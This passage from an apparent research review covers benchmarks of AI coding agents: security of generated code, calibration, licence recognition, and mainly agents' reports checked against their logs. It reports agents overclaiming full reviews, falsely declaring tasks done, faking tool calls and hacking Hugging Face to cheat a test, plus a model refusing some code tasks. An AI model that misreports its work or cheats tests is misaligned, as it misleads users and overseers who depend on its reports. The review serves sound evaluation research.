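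The control run is the better guide to how this benchmark works. The instructions for writing the tests require that a set of tests that cannot run count as failed. If an agent delivers nothing, the project will usually not build or start, so the attacks never run and the security tests fail. Of the 346 attempts that failed the functional tests and received both scores, only 40 passed the security tests, which fits this explanation. The remark about empty programs is wrong about these tests, though it is true of many other security tests, which count any unsuccessful attack as a pass.

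The contradiction doesn't affect the joint rate, since an empty solution fails the functional tests anyway. But it changes the meaning of the separate security score, which counts a program that cannot run as insecure even if it contains no flaw. Claude Fable 5's security score is 25.3%, almost the same as its joint rate of 25.1%. Its security score would probably be higher on a benchmark where broken programs pass. Wu and colleagues call the security score SecPass, while Zhao and colleagues use that name for the joint rate.

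### Most working code keeps the flaw

The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but none had a joint rate above 25.1%. Each agent attempted every task once. The fifth column covers the 271 tasks on which all six produced working code, and the last column gives the share of the 150 flaws that an agent avoided in all three tasks while also producing working code in each.

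| Model | Functional | Joint | Conditional | Conditional, shared tasks | All three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 25.1% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 2.0% |

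DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 have similar joint rates for different reasons. DeepSeek wrote less working code than GLM-5.3, but that code was about as secure. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional rate, but its working code was the least secure. The two leaders are only two tasks apart on the joint rate, so the benchmark doesn't show which is better.

In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports configuration files. It wrote 33 checks, and found and fixed a problem with damaged files. All 14 hidden functional tests passed. But it read the files with a function that can create any kind of object named in them, and all four security tests failed. Its own checks covered ordinary and damaged files but no malicious ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same function and passed all the functional and security tests.

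All six models wrote less working code in the repository tasks than in the function tasks, but their joint rates moved in different directions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 20.0% to 30.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 22.0% to 26.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. Wu and colleagues say the joint rate stayed flat or rose for every model, which is inconsistent with their own figures for DeepSeek. They suggest that code surrounding a small gap can lead an agent to repeat the original mistake, while an agent that writes a whole module can choose a safer design. This could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

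Wu and colleagues also conclude that avoiding a flaw at one scope rarely carries over to the other two, but in their results for Claude Fable 5, success at one scope was good evidence of success at another, though no guarantee. The model avoided 18 of the 150 flaws (12%) at all three scopes and another 39 at one or two. If its successes had been independent, its joint rate of 25% would have given only about two flaws avoided at all three (0.25³ × 150). Based on its counts, when it succeeded in one task, it succeeded in another task with the same flaw about 65% of the time, far above its overall rate of 25%.

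The joint rate varied more with the type of flaw than with the size of the task. Across all six models, it was 34.3% for memory errors, 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch something it shouldn't, and 0.7% for exposure of private information. Careful programmers often prevent memory errors with a check next to the line that needs it. To prevent the other two, an agent has to decide which addresses a server may contact or which data it may reveal, and the specifications don't cover either.

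In one of the information tasks, agents had to define the settings for a tool, including a password. All six agents followed the style of the neighbouring settings, so the tool printed the password whenever it displayed its configuration. Like many real requests, a specification that never mentions security leaves such decisions to the agent. Some of these failures may have occurred because the agents lacked information about how people will use the software, rather than because they could not write the protection. Adding one sentence about security to the prompt raised the joint rate of three of the four models retested by 15 to 22 points. The two weakest categories have only seven and eight flaws, so their exact rates are uncertain.

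These rates don't describe ordinary generated code, because every task comes from a place where a real project had a flaw. For the public flaws, the researchers also favoured those with large repairs in large projects. Some agents appeared to reproduce the original code from memory, including the flaw, so familiarity with a project could lower a model's score.

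## Transparency of explanations, confidence and sources

Tests can show whether code works correctly and whether it is secure, so researchers can score the two together, but they have not agreed on what to test for transparency. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang et al., 2024) reviews 600 papers and sets out principles for eight dimensions of trustworthiness in general-purpose language models. Its benchmark of 16 models measures only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. The paper discusses transparency and accountability but does not score them. Kadam's review of code quality does not include transparency as a dimension.

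Part of the difficulty is that the word covers several different questions. A user who receives the upload function might ask any of these:

| What the user wants to know | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model wrote this code | Why does it join the folder and file name without a check? | No accepted test |
| What the code does | Does it replace an existing file of the same name? | Running the code, one claim at a time |
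| How sure the model is | How likely is the function to pass hidden tests? | Test results for many programs |
| Where the code came from | Did the model copy it, and under what licence? | A match with known code, if the copy is close |

Users of a coding agent also need a record of its actions so they can check whether it did the work it reports.

### Why the model wrote the code

When asked, a model will explain its code, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the process that produced the code. An explanation is faithful if it names what led to the output. A reader who sees only the text can't tell whether it is faithful, and may be convinced by one that isn't. In CodeCrash, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced a function correctly but then took its answer from a false hint, so the written steps did not determine the answer, though they appeared to.

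Techniques that don't rely on the model's own account typically estimate which parts of the input most influenced the output. Yang and colleagues surveyed 146 studies of code models and found that different techniques give inconsistent explanations. If two techniques credit the same output to different words in the prompt, they may be measuring different things, or at least one may be wrong, and there is no known correct explanation to check them against. Even if they agree, they could share an error. The survey also found too little work on explaining generated code, compared with simpler tasks such as predicting whether a file contains a bug.

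Testers can partly check a model's explanation by changing whatever it cites. For example, a model might use a slow hash function, with the explanation that the prompt mentions passwords. If it still uses one after the mention is removed, the explanation is doubtful. If the choice changes, the mention mattered, but other causes may have mattered too.

### What the code does

A description of a program's behaviour is easier to check, because programmers can run the program. Fan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this gives software engineers a source of truth that most other users of language models lack, and called for more research on explanations as an output in their own right. Programmers can write a test for the claim that the upload function never replaces an existing file, for example, but the usual scoring methods judge an explanation as a whole instead of testing its claims.

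One method compares the explanation with a programmer's description, often by counting shared words. This has the same weakness as comparing the text of two programs. "Saves the file and replaces any existing copy" and "saves the file and keeps any existing copy" differ by one word, but at most one is true of a given function. If the programmer correctly wrote the first, the second would score higher than a correct explanation in different words.

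Human ratings measure whether an explanation helps the reader, which depends on who is reading. Students in *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models* (2022) seemed to prefer short summaries to line-by-line accounts. In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023), students gave short explanations low ratings, and the 40% who commented on length did not agree on the ideal. Ratings are also a poor measure of accuracy. The students in the 2022 study found the explanations useful even though some explanations left out details, and readers who need an explanation are unlikely to notice what it leaves out. In the *Can Developers Prompt?* (2024) experiment, developers understood a function better with longer explanations, but the researchers warn that explanations can mislead when they don't address what the reader needs to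 know.

LLM judges are cheaper than human raters but don't always prefer the same answers. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), a dataset of judged answers to coding requests, includes written principles that favor "comprehensive" and "exhaustive" explanations. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want such explanations by comparing 13 judges with the choices of real users. Their data included 500 coding conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two answers and pick the better one. A language model noted which answer in each pair did better on criteria such as length or clarity, and the researchers then estimated how much weight the users and the judges gave to each criterion. The judges preferred longer explanations, while the users preferred shorter ones.

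A benchmark that relies on such a judge could therefore reward a model for writing more than its users want. The students who disliked short explanations were beginners, so their preference doesn't contradict this result, but benchmark designers have to choose whose preferences to count. Even the best judges agreed with users only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the type of task. People also disagreed, so there may be no single right answer. In a small sample of 30 chat pairs, the human annotators' majority choice matched the user's 70% of the time.

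### How sure the model is

Confidence is easier to score, because tests show whether the model was right. The tester can calculate a confidence value from the probabilities the model gave to each token as it wrote, or ask the model for a percentage. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the standard definition of perfect calibration, which for generated programs amounts to

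Pr(program is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the programs it gives an 80% chance of working should work. A single program cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because the program either works or doesn't.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the programs into groups by confidence, usually ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and pass rate in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score works on individual programs:

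Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in program i, and yᵢ is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which six pass. The table compares three ways in which it might rate them.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.38 |
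| 60% for all ten | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% for five (four pass), 40% for five (two pass) | (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |

A model that says 60% every time has no calibration error, but it gives the user no help in deciding which programs to check. The mixed ratings are just as well calibrated and far more useful. The skill score captures the difference by comparing the Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the overall pass rate b:

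Skill = 1 − Brier score / (b × (1 − b))

In this example, b × (1 − b) is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A positive skill score means the ratings carry information about individual programs.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. Among thousands of completed lines of code with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, and a very likely line can still be wrong. Codex was well calibrated at predicting the next token, the task it was trained on.

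The researchers then rescaled the confidence values by fitting a curve to known test results, a method called Platt scaling. The average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of this improvement did not make the values more informative. Where the original values carried no information, the curve moved them all to the overall pass rate, like the model that always reports 60% confidence. The best skill score after rescaling was 0.15, for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, which is respectable given that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. But the curves did not always transfer to new tasks. One fitted to line completions gave an average skill score of −1.28 on whole functions.

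*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) finds much the same problem in four newer open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the harder of its benchmarks, CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks with high average token confidence, giving a Brier score of 0.856. Rescaling the confidence cut the score to 0.061, but always stating 6.5% would also score 0.061 (0.065 × 0.935). The skill score, which measures improvement over that baseline, was about 0.001.

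None of 17 uncertainty measures taken from the generated code was consistently the best at picking out failures. Given one failing and one passing program, the best measure for each model and benchmark ranked the failing one as riskier 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling a model to write code only if it was more than 95% confident, and otherwise to say "I don't know", did not reliably help. In one case, a model asked to check for a difference of two squares confidently wrote a check for a sum of two squares.

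Larger models running as agents are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. A second agent running the same model then inspected each patch without running tests and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Successful patch rated above failed one |
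|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column, where 50% is chance, shows the more serious problem. A user who knew about the overconfidence could subtract 40 points from GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, but would still not know which patches to trust. When the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs, its estimates became more realistic. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount for successful patches (0.11) as for failed ones (0.12), so the agent had become more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 0.08 for successful patches and 0.16 for failed ones, which is more promising, but with 100 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

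A model's low confidence can be as uninformative as its high confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate its chance of success during tasks, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The drop was similar whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore adds scores for how useful confidence is in practice, such as the success rate when an agent attempts only the half of its tasks it is most confident about.

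Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three models write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks. They asked each model how likely its code was to work and, separately, how likely it was to be secure. The models were generally overconfident, and their estimates of whether the code worked were worse than their estimates of whether it was secure. The study's False Trust rate is the share of all programs that were insecure even though the model rated them at least 80% likely to be secure.

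The security results have a design flaw. The model was asked to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but any program that failed those tests was scored as insecure. A model that answered the question perfectly would therefore look overconfident whenever its code didn't work.

All these scores depend on the quality of the tests. For example, if GPT-4 had stated 88% confidence in every HumanEval answer, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated on the original tests but 12 points overconfident on the stricter EvalPlus tests. The standard is even less clear for descriptions of code. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) applies the Brier score to summaries of programs, which requires first deciding what counts as a correct summary.

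### Where the code came from

Code models are trained on open-source software, which people may reuse if they follow its licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 require little more than a notice that credits the original and mentions any changes. Copyleft licences such as the GPL generally require that software built on the code carry the same licence. A user who unknowingly receives a copy of someone's code from a model can't follow the terms of its licence.

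*CodeIPPrompt* (2023) tested models with prompts taken from licensed code, measured how closely their output resembled the original code, and reported violations in every model. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, object that reusing open-source code is not in itself a violation, because the licences allow it on certain conditions. Their benchmark tests whether a model that reproduces existing code can name that code's licence.

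To do this, they first had to distinguish copying from coincidence, since two programmers can write the same short function independently. Copyright law has a concept for this, "striking similarity", which means a resemblance too close to have arisen independently. To turn it into a rule, the team used WizardCoder, a model with public training data. They had it complete 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 that it had not seen, and settled on four conditions:

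- The original function's body has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The similarity between the two texts is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- At least one comment is identical.

Only 24 completions met all four conditions, and all were for functions from the training data. On a new set of 20,000 functions, WizardCoder and a second model produced 33 more matches, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers reviewed these 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

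The rule therefore seems to raise few false alarms, though the test was lenient because the researchers had excluded any unseen function that resembled something in the training data. This left unusual functions that a model would rarely match by accident. The rule also misses some likely copies. It did not count one 27-line function with a similarity of 0.88 to the original, because the function had few branches and no matching comment.

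The benchmark itself has 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files that state their licence at the top. The model receives the lines that come before a function's body and writes the rest. If the result meets all four conditions, the tester asks the model for the licence and compares its answer with the one in the file. These are the results for five of the 14 models, published in November 2024:

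| Model | Strikingly similar functions | Correct licence, permissive | Correct licence, copyleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | No cases |

Across all 14 models, 25 of the copied functions had copyleft licences, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified any of these licences correctly, getting two right. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out any mention of copyleft, but guessing is a simpler explanation. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would get about 84% of those right and none of the copyleft ones. GPT-4o got 85% and none, so its score is not evidence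 that it recognised where the code came from, just as a low calibration error is not evidence that a model can tell good programs from bad.

The benchmark's overall score is also hard to interpret. It is

(1 − N + 2P + 4C) / 7

where N is the share of strikingly similar functions, and P and C are the shares of correct answers for permissive and copyleft licences. Since N never exceeds 0.022, the amount of copying changes the score by 0.003 at most. A model with no copyleft cases gets full marks for C, so StarCoder2 scores 0.78 with 23% of its licences right, while GPT-4o scores 0.385 with 74% right. The separate figures are more informative.

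All of these models are now obsolete, so the rates are a poor guide to how much current models copy. Even in 2024, the rates did not reflect ordinary use, because code that appears in many projects is easier for a model to memorise.

The origin and licence of generated code can be checked objectively only in part. A script can establish that two texts match and that a file states a particular licence. But the same code may appear elsewhere under a different licence, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes how to handle such duplicates as an open problem. It also notes that automated licence detectors produce both false positives and false negatives. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches for the likely origin and licence of generated code, so that the user need not rely on the model's answer. Such a search can find similar code but cannot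 prove that the model learned from it. To prove that, researchers would have to trace the output to particular training examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code*, noted that methods for doing this had shown promise in other fields but were untested on code. Outsiders could not apply these methods to most commercial models, because the companies do not publish their training data.

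## Checking an agent's report against what it did

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are requests that the surrounding software carries out and can log along with their results. Readers can use this log to check what the agent did, although nobody can look up why the model chose a particular line of code. If an agent reports that it tested the upload function on a picture, they can check whether the log shows that test.

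This comparison works only if the agent cannot alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

A wrong report of success can also damage later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each request building on the last. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of those given in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and if those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Sending the agent a single "that's wrong" message after a failure and allowing one round of repair raised the completion rate for chains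 to 59%.

Comparing an agent's report with the log of its actions can catch overclaims, which are statements in the report that the log contradicts. It would not catch all of the failures above, because a report that the tests passed may be true.

### Five review tasks

*OverclaimBench*, a benchmark by Smyth and colleagues, uses tasks in which the amount of work is easy to count. The agent has to review a set of files and write a short report.

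| Scenario | What the agent must decide | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | What the main risks in a billing service are | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a set of cloud settings | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Whether a collection of proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
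| Sprint planning | What a software team should work on next | 519 | 3 |

The tasks are long but feasible. Even the largest set of files fills only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) among the eight commercial models. The commercial models ran in their makers' own agent software, such as Claude Code or Codex, and four open models ran in Claude Code. The prompts put no pressure on the agent to cheat and included a request to state how it had scoped its review.

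To measure what an agent read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in the result of a tool call, including a search that returned only that line. Merely seeing the file's name didn't count. Anything read by a subagent, a helper to which the main agent hands part of the work, was also included.

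The planted defects show whether the unread files mattered. In the security audit, for instance, the billing service stores full card numbers, and in the infrastructure review someone has switched off the response to a fraud alarm. Before running any agents, the team recorded every line needed to identify each defect. They checked that a model could find the defect when given only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing once they had repaired the defect. If a defect depended on several files, the model also had to miss it when any one of them was missing.

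If an agent did not touch every file, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gives its report one of three labels:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | The report says the agent read certain files in full, but it never touched at least one of them | Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full |
| Omission | The report makes no such claim but doesn't mention the gap | GPT-5.6 Terra touched 136 of 221 files and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all of them |
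| Admission | The report says that the review was incomplete | Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of 240 proofs line by line and named the main group it had not read |

Terra's statement was true. But compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and many readers would take the statement to mean that Terra had reviewed all 221 files.

### Incomplete reviews and missed defects

The 12 models produced 1,140 runs. Each model attempted every scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three that involved code. In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent missed at least one file. Of these incomplete reviews, 409 were overclaims, 213 were omissions and 152 were admissions. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs misleading.

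| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. (The paper's discussion says that overclaiming runs were 1.8 times more likely to miss at least one defect, but the figures count defects, not runs.)

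The misses came mainly from unread text, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap did worst, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot, but their users knew that something remained to be checked. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 files and "not a sample". It had touched 175, and the one defect it missed was in a file it never opened, where a user who believed the report would have had no reason to look.

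An agent can also open a file without reviewing it properly. When a model was given a single flawed proof, some runs approved it after restating the faulty step in its correct form, which left the error out of the model's account. These reports also contained the claim that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. This kind of false claim can't be detected from a log of opened files.

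### How the definition changes the ranking

Benchmarks that count only explicit falsehoods can rank models very differently from those that also count silence. The table shows five of the 12 models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Overclaims | Omissions | Misleading, all runs | Misleading, incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 8 | 54 | 62% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 | 46 | 74% | 90% |
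| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 22 | 56% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 0 | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48 | 14 | 62% | 83% |

Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims of the 12 models. When omissions are also counted, it ties with Claude Sonnet 5 for eighth place, and Claude Opus 5 moves from sixth to first. Opus 5 either admitted or denied every gap, so it had no omissions.

An explicit false claim is arguably worse than an omission, because even a careful reader can't guard against it, whereas they might notice that a report never says the agent read everything. But the prompts asked how the agent had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files failed to answer a direct request. A score based only on false claims would also reward vagueness. Gemini 3.1 Pro touched 21 of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had "cross-checked" all 240, and the judge labelled this an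 omission.

Yang and colleagues, who studied unfaithful reports in real programming sessions, warn of the same incentive. They propose testing a scoring method on three reports of identical work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one that hedges so much that it hides real progress. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate report should get full credit for reporting.

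The rate at which an agent misleads its users also depends on which runs are counted. Over all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol misled its users less often than Grok-4.6 because it touched every file in 41 runs, compared with Grok's 18. But when Sol's review was incomplete, it almost never disclosed this. The rate over all runs is more useful for choosing an agent, and the rate over incomplete runs for studying how a model reports its own shortcomings.

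This affects one of the paper's main conclusions. In a further experiment, six Claude and GPT models did 600 reviews without subagents and 600 with an instruction to use them. Subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage without improving honesty. However, the number of misleading reports, calculated from these figures, fell from 276 to 183. The incomplete reviews in the two groups also may not be comparable. With subagents, the agents touched 97.3% of files on average, so the remaining gaps were probably smaller and easier to overlook.

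Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training is the cause, because a grader who sees only a convincing report may reward it even if the work wasn't done. OpenAI had reported that training GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure reduced the kind of false claims its earlier o3 model made. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

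### Claims that agents took back

OverclaimBench checks only statements about which files an agent read. Yang and colleagues looked for any false or unsupported claim about an agent's work in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents. They started with earlier annotations of inaccurate reporting and selected cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Two researchers compared each claim with the session's log and sorted 339 by type. They set aside another 56 because they could not tell from the logs what had happened.

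| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of missing sound as an established fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

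(Some claims belong to more than one type.)

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it wrote "Done", but it had not fulfilled the user's request. A checker that looked only for fabricated actions would have found none. To judge such a claim, a checker has to work out what the user asked for and what the evidence establishes, which is much harder than listing the files the agent opened.

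Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. The underlying software failures could explain some of this dissatisfaction.

These cases include only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded, so they cannot show how common such errors are. To measure the rate, the team separately sampled 435 reports and found an unfaithful claim in 162 of them, the 37.24% mentioned at the start of this reference. Of those 162 reports, 100 had more than one.

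In *AgentSWE*, where coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the log. All nine claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the log. In one case, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations worked, one round after a judge had told it that none of them matched. The sample is small, but it suggests that claims of success need checking more than admissions of failure do.

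*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much lower figure for the same SWE-chat collection. An LLM judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Transluce's published rubric defines overselling broadly, to include statements that the log contradicts and statements that something works when the agent never checked. A general invitation to report any problems does not excuse an unrun test, because the agent's warning has to name the specific gap.

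The 1.8% includes only severe cases. A case is severe if the agent was flagrantly misleading, for instance by reporting success after seeing a test fail, or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live. A miscounted list of tasks would be included in the 37.24% but would not normally be severe. One study also counts reports while the other counts sessions, so the two rates don't contradict each other.

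### How much a summary may leave out

A report that listed every action would be useless, so some omissions must be legitimate. This objection applies especially to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which measures how many of an agent's actions its final report mentions. The study took all 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat and, where a session had both a log and a final report, matched each statement in the report with the log. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model that saw only the report then tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

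The researchers concede that a complete report would be as long as the log, and say their finding is how much shorter the reports are and what they leave out. But their method makes a low score almost inevitable. It matches each statement with at most one action, so a sentence like "I updated all twelve files" gets credit for only one. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four statements, which could cover at most 6.8% of the actions (4/59). Even if all four were correct, the F1 score would be only 0.13.

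The omission score is also a weak indicator of whether the work was sound. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. The one-in-eleven figure therefore fairly describes how condensed these reports are, but it is not evidence that they mislead anyone.

A better test is whether a report contains what its reader needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 37 SWE-bench Verified tasks in four stages: investigating the problem, fixing it, testing the fix and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model extracted facts such as failures, decisions and risks from the log and wrote questions about a sample of them. The same model then tried to answer the questions, once from the agent's reports so far and once from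 the full log.

It scored 92.7% with the full log and 52.0% with the reports alone. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could supply the information but had not put it in their reports. In one Django task, the agent realised that, with certain custom user accounts, a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its reports never conveyed this condition.

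Xu and colleagues answer the objection that summaries must omit things in several ways. The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks that the agents had solved, so it does not depend on unfinished work. They also had two language models label 200 of the questions by whether a supervisor would need the answer. The gap was 36.1 points on the 125 that both marked as relevant. It was 36.9 points on 74 questions that did not ask for exact names or numbers, so it did not depend on those details either.

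Length explains only part of the loss. When a model with access to the full log rewrote the reports at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose from 67.2% to 75.5% on the stages tested, still well below the share with the full log. Human annotators also found that more than half of the missing information concerned matters the report mentioned in too little detail to answer the question, so a benchmark that only checked for mentions would have missed these gaps.

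These replies are good evidence that routine reports omit useful information, though the evidence consists largely of language models' opinions about what a supervisor needs. No human supervisor used the reports to make a decision. A reader who can ask the agent for more, and knows there is something to ask about, also loses less than the gap suggests.

### Whether an agent should read every file

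An experienced engineer planning a team's work might search 519 documents for urgent items instead of reading them all, and Smyth and colleagues accept that targeted searches and selective reading can be legitimate. They therefore count a file as touched after one line, and never treat partial reading of a touched file as an overclaim. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol read 57% of the lines in the proof review but touched every file, so its statement that it had read all 240 proofs did not count as an overclaim. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

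The 67.9% figure is therefore not a rate of bad work. The 80.4% figure is the stronger finding, because an agent that read selectively could have avoided a misleading label by saying that it had. Claude Opus 5 did this in one release check, reporting that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the rest for particular kinds of mistake.

Both figures come from deliberately demanding tasks. Smaller, simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers made the sets larger and spread the evidence across files. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The rates should not be applied to a short bug fix, where an agent has much less to skip.

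### What the judge decides

To test the consistency of OverclaimBench's judge, Smyth and colleagues had it label each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight labels agreed in 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission, both of which count as misleading, and resampling the labels moved the overall rates by less than one point.

Consistency does not establish accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake eight times. If it was too strict about what counts as an explicit claim, for example, it would have counted too many omissions and too few overclaims for some models. Gemini's "cross-checked" is a borderline case. The combined rate is more reliable than the split between the two labels, and Grok-4.6's lead on explicit claims depends on that split.

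Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their judge against a human, and it failed. The judge had to decide whether anything in the log supported a given statement. On a sample of 99 statements, it accepted 67%, while the human accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the judge's finding that 35.3% of all statements were unsupported. OverclaimBench's judge has an easier task because it receives a list of the untouched files and only has to interpret the report.

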